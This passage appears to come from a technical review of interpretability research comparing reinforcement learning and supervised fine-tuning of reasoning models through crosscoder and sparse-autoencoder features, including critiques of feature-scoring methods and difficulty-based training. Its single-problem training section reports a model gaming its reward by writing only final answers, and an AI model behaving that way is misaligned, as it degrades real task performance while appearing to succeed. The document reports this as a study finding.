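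Cutting the training texts short may also have put distilled models at a disadvantage. The team cut off the reasoning models' solutions at 2,048 tokens, but distilled Llama 8B and QwQ-32B both average about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500, according to measurements by Yan and colleagues. The vectors for these models were therefore trained on little text from the later parts of solutions, where much of the rechecking happens.

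The two groups are also hard to compare because their categories describe different behaviour. The SAEs for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models found categories such as calculating, listing the given data and recalling formulas, which any base model trained on textbooks has seen. None of these models has a category for backtracking or self-checking, although the largest has one for weighing options. Three of the four distilled models have categories for rechecking earlier steps and for expressing uncertainty. The 76% therefore doesn't show that a base model can be made to backtrack, and it doesn't conflict with Ward and colleagues' failure to produce backtracking in one. The distilled hybrids had a harder task because they also had to reproduce a style of thinking aloud that is rare in ordinary text.

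*Sparse but Critical* offers a simpler explanation for the difference. The Qwen Pilot Team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on worked solutions, which changed its next-token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and these changes occurred throughout the response. So many changes are hard to reproduce with a few vectors, whether they reflect new mechanisms or only a new writing style, and counting them cannot distinguish between the two.

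The comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation would be more informative if both groups of models had the same base models and training problems. Only Qwen2.5-32B is a base model in both groups, and the two models trained from it had different training data. The next section describes experiments that compare the two kinds of training using a shared dictionary of features.

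## Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared in one feature space

Shi and colleagues compared matched pairs of models, unlike the models behind Venhoff and colleagues' recovery figures of 76% and 11%. They trained two versions of each base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and one with SFT, and compared their activations using crosscoders. They posted the paper in April 2026 and published it in July at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

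They conclude that SFT gives a model many features of its own while reinforcement learning gives it few. They also claim that a small set of features, strengthened by reinforcement learning, causes the improvement on subjects other than mathematics. The evidence for the feature counts is much better than the evidence for this causal claim.

### The models and their scores

Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and later repeated the feature comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, they used standard GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. For SFT, they used solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with correct final answers, so the SFT models are distilled models. Both methods made one pass through the problems and updated all the weights.

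The table gives accuracy in percent. The last five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and common sense.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
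| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT in all 16 comparisons, but outside mathematics much of its lead comes from the SFT models getting worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning changed the five general scores by between −1.5 and +4.4 points, while SFT lowered all five, with CommonsenseQA falling 47.5 points.

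The only very large gain outside mathematics is Qwen3-4B's rise from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the base model scored at about chance level. But it answered 78.5% of SciQ's science questions correctly, so its low CommonsenseQA score more likely reflects trouble with the answer format than a lack of common sense.

The team scored these benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness, which may also have lowered the SFT models' scores. By default, this standard test suite compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without letting it write any reasoning first. If the team kept this default, a model that had learned to think at length before answering had to answer immediately. Its low scores might then reflect this mismatch as much as forgotten knowledge.

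### Scoring a feature by its decoder norms

A crosscoder gives each feature one strength, shared by all the models, and a separate direction for each model. For models i with activations h⁽ⁱ⁾ on the same token, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)} h^{(i)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{(i)} = \sum_k z_k\, d_k^{(i)} + b^{(i)}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

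$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big\lVert h^{(i)} - \hat h^{(i)} \big\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k z_k \sum_i \big\lVert d_k^{(i)} \big\rVert$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction of every model's activations. The other term is a penalty that shrinks a model's direction for a feature when the feature contributes little to that model's reconstruction. The length of the direction, its decoder norm, therefore indicates how much of the feature the model has. Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders on the middle layer with β = 2 and 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

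For a crosscoder covering a base model B and a trained model T, they score each feature by its normalized relative norm (NRN):

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{(T)}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{(B)}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{(T)}\rVert_1}$$

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An NRN of 1 marks a feature found only in the trained model, 0 one found only in the base model, and 0.5 an evenly shared one. For a crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models together, the Model Attribution Score (MAS) divides each model's norm by the sum of all three:

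$$\mathrm{MAS}_k^{(i)} = \frac{\lVert d_k^{(i)}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{(B)}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{(S)}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{(R)}\rVert_1}$$

Suppose a feature has the direction (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) in the base and RL models and (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1) in the SFT model. The norms are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, so its MAS for the SFT model is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. It appears as feature B in this table of invented examples:

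| Feature | Norms (base, SFT, RL) | NRN, SFT against base | NRN, RL against base | MAS (base, SFT, RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| B | 0.2, 1.8, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 |
| C | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
| D | 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 |

All three models share feature A. SFT added B, both kinds of training strengthened C, and SFT almost removed D. A three-model crosscoder is useful for cases like C, because with two separate crosscoders it would be hard to see that both kinds of training had strengthened the same feature.

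### Many new features after SFT, few after reinforcement learning

Most features had an NRN near 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced a substantial number above 0.8, some close to 1, and a fair number close to 0. Those close to 0 suggest that the model had lost some of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning produced very few features near 0 or 1. The three-model crosscoder showed the same contrast for both Qwen models, and the Llama results were similar.

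Shi and colleagues attribute this contrast to the supervision, because SFT specifies every token of a solution and GRPO does not. That is plausible, but the runs also differed in how far they could move the weights. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and with Adam, the usual optimiser, step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate. At the stated batch sizes, SFT took about 367 steps and reinforcement learning about 734, so SFT could have moved each weight roughly 25 times as far. Such a gap in learning rates is normal, so the result fairly describes the two methods as people use them. Showing that the kind of supervision matters in itself would also require an SFT run that stays as close to the base model as the RL run does.

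The crosscoders' training text probably widened the contrast as well. Half of it was long reasoning written by R1, and the SFT models had just learned from another model to write similar reasoning, so their activations likely differed most from the base model's on this kind of text.

It is also unclear how much of the change would recur in a second training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of SAE features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, that most strongly tended to be active together. They then measured how much two models' lists differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. SFT models were 0.057 to 0.062 from the base and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, so the change from SFT was larger than the variation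 between runs. GRPO models were 0.034 to 0.039 from the base and 0.035 to 0.039 from each other, so on this measure the effect of GRPO could not be distinguished from the variation between runs.

This result agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that SFT changes a model more than RL does. But the GRPO runs were short and taught the model to call software functions, and the team measured activations on general text, so longer training on mathematics might produce changes that are easier to detect. The result is mainly a reason for caution in interpreting the few features that seem specific to a single RL run.

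### Do the features keep changing places?

Shi and colleagues also tracked the features during training. They saved each model five times, trained a separate crosscoder on each saved version and the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest NRN. In the SFT model, many features from the early lists were still on the final one. In the RL model, consecutive lists shared almost no features until late in training. The team concludes that the features stabilize early in SFT, while reinforcement learning keeps reordering them.

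A simpler explanation for the RL model's low overlap is that it had few distinctive features, which would produce low overlap whether or not training kept reordering them. The analysis compares lists of top features from five separately trained crosscoders, although the same paper points out that feature numbers from such crosscoders do not correspond. The heavy overlap for SFT suggests that they did correspond to some extent, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same random weights, but retraining a crosscoder still adds noise to every score. A little noise won't change the SFT list if its top features have an NRN near 0.95 and most others are near 0.5, but it will replace most of the RL list if the top features score 0.60 and hundreds of others score 0.59. Two unrelated lists of 50 from a dictionary of 10,000 would share only 0.25 features on average.

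*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of materials for an anonymous paper, describes a control in which researchers retrain the dictionary with the same recipe on an unchanged model. Any movement of the features must then come from the retraining. Features move under this control, so claims about how features develop need it as a baseline.

A better design would train one crosscoder on the saved versions. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* for groups of three pretraining checkpoints, and checked across three random seeds that the crosscoders reconstructed the checkpoints' activations well. They also scored features by their estimated effect on the model's answers instead of by decoder norm. If removing a feature would shift the score for the right answer by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints, the checkpoints' shares of the total effect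 are 10%, 10% and 80%. Applied to Shi's models, this method would show when the features start to affect answers, which decoder norms cannot show.

### When a crosscoder mislabels a feature

Decoder norms can also incorrectly indicate which model has a feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two errors caused by the kind of loss that Shi and colleagues use.

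The error they call complete shrinkage occurs when both models have a feature but one has less of it. Suppose the feature should contribute 2.4 to the trained model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's whenever it fires. With β = 2, the crosscoder chooses for each model the contribution x that minimises

$$(a - x)^2 + 2x$$

where a is the correct contribution. The solution is a − 1, or zero if a is less than 1. The trained model's contribution becomes 1.4 and the base model's becomes zero. The NRN is then 1, the value for a feature that the base model lacks entirely. Without the penalty it would have been 2.4/3.2, or 0.75.

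In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two copies, one for each model. If the feature has strength z and both directions have length 1, the penalty is z(1 + 1) for the shared version and z(1 + 0) + z(0 + 1) for the two copies, which is the same. The loss therefore does not favor the shared version, and in the split version the trained model's copy looks like a feature that training created.

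To find such errors, Minder and colleagues tested whether a supposedly new feature helps to reconstruct the base model after all. For each feature they found the multiple s of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$s_{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_s \sum_x \big\lVert s\, z_k(x)\, d_k^{(T)} - h^{(B)}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

They did the same for the trained model and took the ratio of the two values. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two errors apart, they repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, and most failed the test.

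Minder and colleagues also tested whether the norms identify features that affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. In the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest norm scores did no better than those with lower scores. But they did better in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, a method that limits how many features may be active and does not penalise their norms. Over the first nine tokens measured, the top half of the features reduced the difference from the chat model's output by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

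Shi and colleagues did not run these checks, so some of the features they count as specific to SFT probably exist in the base model too. The overall contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning should still hold, because the same loss found few such features after reinforcement learning. But shrinkage can make a feature that is only weaker in one model look absent from it, and SFT would create more opportunities for this error because it changes activations more.

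Decoder norms can also make different features look shared, because they ignore direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but have the same length, so a feature with these two directions has an NRN of 0.5. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, found this problem when comparing two small models, an ordinary one and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Their improved crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts, but some of the shared features still had exactly opposite directions in the two models. They had trained both models from scratch. A fine-tuned model stays much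 closer to its base, so the error should be smaller when comparing those two.

It may not be negligible, though. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training models on human preferences, measuring angles as well as norms. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), mainly rotated features that the model shared with its base, a change that NRN would miss. The effects of a single method also varied between model families. Shi and colleagues report no angles, so reinforcement learning may have changed the base model's features more than their norms suggest.

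### Choosing 50 features and 16 features

To find features behind the gains outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues took the five multiple-choice benchmarks and collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They recorded both models' activations at the last token of each question and scored each feature by the average difference in strength:

$$\mathrm{Score}_k = \mathrm{mean}_{x}\big[z_k^{(R)}(x) - z_k^{(B)}(x)\big]$$

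For each benchmark, the team kept the features that scored more than 20% of the highest score. The lists for different benchmarks overlapped heavily, in some cases by over 80%. Fifty features were on all five lists for Qwen3-4B, and 16 were for Qwen2.5-7B. The team calls these shared features "generalization-controlling features".

This method needs no list of reasoning words, but it does not compare these questions with any others. A feature that reinforcement learning strengthened at the end of every question, including those that both models got right, would score just as well. All five benchmarks are multiple choice, so their prompts probably end similarly, perhaps with "Answer:". Features for that position would appear on all five lists even if they had nothing to do with reasoning. This is a real possibility because Du and colleagues found formatting features after GRPO.

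The feature strengths are also questionable. The crosscoder learned to compute each strength from the models' activations together, but Shi and colleagues encoded each model separately with its own part of the encoder. Suppose both models have the same activation, with a value of 2 in the relevant direction, and the encoder gives the base model a weight of 0.3 and the RL model a weight of 0.7. With no offset, the strengths would be 0.6 and 1.4, so the feature would score 0.8 even though the models' activations are identical.

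### Removing and amplifying the features

Shi and colleagues then set the selected features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed strength of 3.0 in the base models. They tested both interventions only on questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had solved. They repeated this on LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physical situations), which they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the accuracy of random guessing for comparison.

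| Benchmark | Guessing | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B-RL | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B-RL | Set to 3.0, Qwen3-4B-Base | Set to 3.0, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 25% | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
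| LogiQA | 25% | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features are necessary for generalization, and that the base model already has the relevant knowledge but does not activate it. These conclusions would fit the amplification view of RLVR well. The results look impressive, and all 28 changes go in the predicted direction.

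The team's choice of questions all but guaranteed the direction of both changes. The base model starts at 0% and the RL model at 100%, so the base model's score can only rise and the RL model's can only fall. Even an intervention that made both models guess at random would raise the base model's score by 25 points on four-option questions and lower the RL model's by 75.

Only seven of the 14 gains exceed what guessing would give. These are the gains on CommonsenseQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge for both models, and on OpenBookQA for Qwen3-4B but not Qwen2.5-7B. Neither model's gain on HeadQA exceeds that level, and neither do any of the four gains on LogiQA and PIQA. Those four matter most because the team had not used those benchmarks to select the features.

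The problem is clearest in PIQA, because its questions have only two options. Changing a wrong answer from the base model always makes it right, and changing a right answer from the RL model always makes it wrong. The results therefore show how often each intervention changed the answer (28% and 33% in the base models, 18% and 12% in the RL models), but not whether it pushed the models towards correct answers.

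Guessing is also a lenient baseline for the other benchmarks. The base model's original answer is wrong on every selected question, so an intervention that switched it to another option at random would be right 33% of the time with four options and 25% with five. Even these rates may be too low, because the selected questions are ones where training changed the answer. On many of them, the right answer was probably a close second in the base model's probabilities, so almost any intervention might switch the model to it. Similarly, the RL model may have given the right answer only slightly more probability than another option, so almost any intervention might make it answer wrongly.

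A few results are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is well above all of these baselines, unless the right answer was usually the second choice. Qwen3-4B's gain of 36.0 points on CommonsenseQA also exceeds them, but the base model scored at chance on the whole benchmark, so the features may have helped it with the answer format.

Some of the samples also seem to be small. The paper does not give their sizes, but 32 is the smallest number of questions that produces both of Qwen2.5-7B's figures for OpenBookQA. With 32 questions, zeroing would have changed seven answers and clamping four. The questions also do not always represent real improvement. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower on CommonsenseQA after reinforcement learning, so more of its answers must have gone from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet the method counted the newly correct ones as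 examples of generalization.

### The control that would settle it

Shi and colleagues report no intervention on random features, and their July abstract makes the same causal claim. They have released their code, so another group could run this control. The group would draw many random sets of features, with 50 per set for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, choosing features with similar last-token strengths and decoder norms to the selected ones. It would then zero and clamp them in the same way on the same questions.

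Testing the models on entire benchmarks would also help, because an intervention that corrects some answers may make others wrong. SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 869 of them correctly before training. The RL model scored 3.8 points higher, so the selected set must contain at least 38 questions. If it contained 45, a 55.6% gain would mean 25 more correct answers. Clamping would cancel that gain if it made 3% of the 869 correct answers wrong.

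If zeroing the features undoes what reinforcement learning added, the RL model's wrong answers should mostly match the base model's answers. If zeroing only disturbs the model, its wrong answers should be spread more widely over the incorrect options.

In the closest existing experiment, reported in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained on mathematics with GRPO and low-rank adapters. The features specific to the GRPO-trained model reappeared across random seeds. But in an ablation test on 100 paired cases, removing them did not have a detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of matched magnitude.

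They also compared the base model with itself. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of the 12 training runs produced model-specific features. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoder produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the comparison with the GRPO model, and they were about as stable across seeds. A crosscoder can therefore produce many stable "model-specific" features even when there is only one model.

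Fujisawa and Kondo's result shows that features from an experiment very similar to Shi and colleagues' can look convincing by every descriptive measure and still fail against a matched control. It doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who chose features that were stronger on particular questions, whereas Fujisawa and Kondo chose features specific to the trained model. A test with 100 cases could also miss a moderate effect.

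## Training on easy, medium and hard problems

Shi and colleagues compared training methods on a fixed set of problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, posted in May 2026, instead compares models trained with GRPO on easy, medium or hard problems, and tracks which features grew in each case. It reports a shared core of reasoning features that grew on every training set, and another 35 that grew only on hard problems. The benchmark scores are good evidence that training on hard problems alone works poorly. The evidence about features is much weaker, because the researchers chose the features with a rule whose false-positive rate is unknown and never ablated or steered any of them.

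### Sorting problems by eight attempts

The team had the untrained model try each problem eight times, the size of a GRPO group. They called a problem easy if all eight rollouts were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. The problems came from the training set of MATH, which contains 7,500 competition questions. Training lasted 58 steps of 128 problems, so the run on the full set went through it about once. The runs on subsets used the same number of rollouts, so they repeated problems.

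The table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks: AMC, MATH-500, AIME 2024, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| Full set | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

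Both Qwen models did much worse when trained on hard problems alone than when trained on the full set. The larger model ended slightly below its starting score and 11 points below its score after training on the full set. Noise is unlikely to explain that 11-point gap.

The advantage of medium problems over the full set is much less certain. For the 1.5B model it is 0.45 points. One AIME problem is worth 3.33 points on AIME and 0.67 points on the five-benchmark average, and the model trained on medium problems solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the full set. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten evaluation runs for benchmarks this small. Scores also vary between training runs. In *SD-Search* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, using five random seeds. The average score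 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, and the spread was larger on small benchmarks. The difficulty study reports one score for each subset and no measure of spread.

The full-data baseline for the 1.5B model is also doubtful. The table of difficulty groups lists its AMC score as 50.76%, the only AMC score in that table that does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 83. A second table in the same paper lists the full-data AMC score as 40.96% and the average as 36.67. In that second table, the row for the hard subset is identical to the untrained model's row in the first. These look like copying errors, and they make differences of about a point impossible to interpret.

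DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct did not improve on any training set, so the evidence for the pattern comes only from two Qwen models. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, report that Qwen2.5 models improve considerably even with spurious rewards, and attribute this to shortcuts through memorised answers. Problems that are useful for training these models may not be useful for training others.

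### One success in eight

When rewards are 0 or 1, the GRPO formula depends only on how many rollouts succeed. If k of G are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With one success in eight, the successful rollout gets √7, or 2.65. With four in eight, each successful rollout gets 1.

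It would be easy to conclude that hard problems pull the model around more than medium ones do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is wrong for the group as a whole. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, they prove that the update from one problem is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

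Here s̄₊ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A group with one success therefore has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split one, and its direction depends on fewer successful solutions. Because s̄₊ is an average over the successful solutions, the peculiarities of each partly cancel when there are four. When there is only one, s̄₊ reflects everything in that solution, including any arithmetic slip that happened to produce the right number.

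*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) compares GRPO's estimate with the advantage calculated from the model's true success probability p. For a correct answer, that advantage is √((1 − p)/p). At p = 2% it is 7, but a group of eight can never give more than 2.65. By this standard, GRPO gives correct answers to hard problems too little credit, so shrinking the 2.65 would not obviously help. The estimate is noisy because successes are rare, and only more rollouts would fix that.

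Most groups of answers to hard problems contain no correct answer. A problem with a 2% success rate gives eight wrong answers 85% of the time, which provides no training signal for GRPO. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Medium problems are by definition the ones that gave mixed results, so the medium subset is roughly the full set without the problems that provide little training signal. That is enough to explain why it does about as well as the full set with the same number of rollouts.

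*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result, which the same reasoning explains. The researchers trained instruction-tuned models on 10% of the available problems, with the same number of problems and updates for each subset. Training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score by 34.2 points, compared with 26.7 for a medium tenth and 3.5 for the easiest. But the hardest tenth were the problems with the lowest success rate in a grade-school set that the model could already mostly solve, so many of them would probably count as medium in the difficulty study. During training, 34.1% of the groups from the hardest tenth contained both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 3.7% from the easiest. Across models and subsets, the share of such mixed groups explained about two thirds of the variation in the gains.

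### Training on a single problem

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on single problems, ten from each group, filling every batch in a run with copies of one problem. The averages below combine each run's scores on the paper's five benchmarks. The model averaged 31.1 before this training.

| Group | Training reward at the start | Mean of ten runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70–0.88 | 35.1 | 33.4, 36.2 |
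| Medium | 0.59–0.81 | 35.5 | 33.9, 37.6 |
| Hard | 0.00–0.43 | 32.6 | 26.0, 39.8 |

The easy and medium problems differed little in difficulty. A problem that the model solves 80% of the time has a 17% chance of being labelled easy, which requires eight correct answers in eight attempts, and is otherwise almost always labelled medium. Eight attempts are too few to separate the two groups cleanly, which matters for any claim that training on each group strengthens features specific to that group.

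The best of the 30 runs used a problem from the hard group, and its average of 39.8 beats the full-data run. But its reward started at 0.43, and a model with that success rate would fail the problem eight times in a row only about 1% of the time, so the problem was probably mislabelled as hard. On three other hard problems, the model never earned any reward. Those runs ended at 33.1, 31.4 and 31.2, close to the untrained model, as the formula predicts. The run that ended at 33.1 solved two more AIME problems than the untrained model despite getting no reward, which suggests how much these averages vary by chance.

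On the remaining six hard problems, the reward rose from 0.02 or less to nearly 1, so the model did find a way to earn it. Two of these runs still ended with scores below the untrained model's, at 26.0 and 29.5. In another example, the average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC and from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500. The model had learned to write only the answer, because that earned the reward. Response length fell before accuracy did, so the team suggests monitoring length as an early warning.

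Some of the "hard" problems involve simple mathematics but have a reference answer that is wrong or formatted differently from the model's. In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the task is to find his total spending. The reference answer is 41, the cost for a single day, so the model gets no reward for the correct total of 574. If one of eight rollouts leaves out the 14 days and answers 41, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65. In another example, the reference answer is 18 and the model writes 18.00. The hard group is defined by failure, so it mixes problems like these with difficult mathematics, and a feature that grows on this group could be responding to wrong reference answers, formatting mismatches or mathematical difficulty.

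In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on a single problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. They acknowledge that part of this gain came from fixing the output format, and the untrained model already scored 65.0% in the difficulty study. Almost every problem they tried helped; the exceptions were two on which the model rarely earned a reward.

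Wang and colleagues' best-known problem asks for a wind speed and has a reference answer of 12.8, although the exact value rounds to 12.7. The untrained model gave 12.8 in only 6.3% of 128 attempts. If the checker accepted only 12.8, the model would fail all eight attempts 59% of the time, and the problem would be classed as hard. Test accuracy in their runs also kept rising for more than a thousand steps after the model had mastered the training problem, so the 58 steps of the difficulty study may be too few to show the full effect of training on a single problem.

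### A dictionary of stable and fast features

To follow features through training, the team used a temporal sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). An ordinary SAE treats every token separately. Bhalla and colleagues reasoned that the topic of a passage changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word, so they designed 20% of the features to be stable across neighbouring tokens and left the other 80% free to change quickly. The stable features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the fast features fill in what is missing.

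An extra term in the training objective, a contrastive loss, keeps the first group stable. Take one pair of neighbouring tokens from each of N texts, and let c_ij be the cosine similarity between the stable features at the later token of text i and those at the earlier token of text j. For each text, the method computes

$$q_i = \frac{e^{c_{ii}}}{e^{c_{i1}} + e^{c_{i2}} + \dots + e^{c_{iN}}}$$

The loss is the average of −log q_i over the texts, and Bhalla and colleagues add the same quantity with the two tokens' roles swapped. The loss is low when a token resembles the one before it in the same text more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them gives a loss of 0.37. If the features changed completely at every token and all the similarities were 0.1, the loss would be 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if the features never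 changed and all the similarities were 1, so making the features constant doesn't lower the loss.

On Gemma 2 2B, the stable features fluctuated less than those of a comparable SAE (0.10 against 0.15 on the paper's measure), and the reconstruction was equally good. They also revealed the subject of a text more clearly. But Bhalla and colleagues trained on general text, and it is less obvious that reasoning should be stable in this sense. For example, a model decides to recheck a sum at one moment, while the topic of the problem, such as geometry, stays the same throughout the solution.

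The difficulty study trained its temporal SAE, which has 24,576 features, on the residual stream after layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the final model from the full-data run. It then froze the SAE and applied it to the saved models from every run, so feature 212, for example, is the same direction in all of them. This avoids the numbering problem that weakened Shi and colleagues' analysis of features during training.

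The temporal version seems to have found features similar to those of an ordinary SAE. The team trained both at the same training step and noted the token on which each feature fires most strongly. That token is a reasoning keyword for 2,837 features in the ordinary SAE and 2,875 in the temporal one, and a digit for 4,044 and 3,447 respectively. If the team kept the 20% share, the stable group consists of the first 4,915 features. It would then include feature 212, which fires on "=", feature 2812, which fires on "There", and feature 3169, which fires mainly on "is". The method is supposed to keep such single-token detectors out of the stable group.

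### The rule for a difficulty-specific feature

The team computed each feature's ReasonScore at each saved step. The score is high when the feature fires strongly and broadly on a list of reasoning words and little elsewhere. A feature counts as unique to one difficulty if, on that difficulty, the Spearman correlation between its score and the training step exceeds 0.55 and its gain from early to late training is in the top 0.5% of all features. On each of the other two difficulties, the correlation must be below 0.30 and the gain at most half as large. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 if the score rises at every step, by whatever amount.

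This made-up feature qualifies as unique to hard problems:

| Training problems | Spearman correlation | Gain in ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.72 | 0.0030 (top 0.5%) |
| Medium | 0.28 | 0.0014 |
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

The feature also grew on medium problems, by nearly half as much. If its correlation there had been 0.31, it would not have counted as "unique" under the rule. The label depends on several thresholds, so some unique features may differ only moderately between difficulties.

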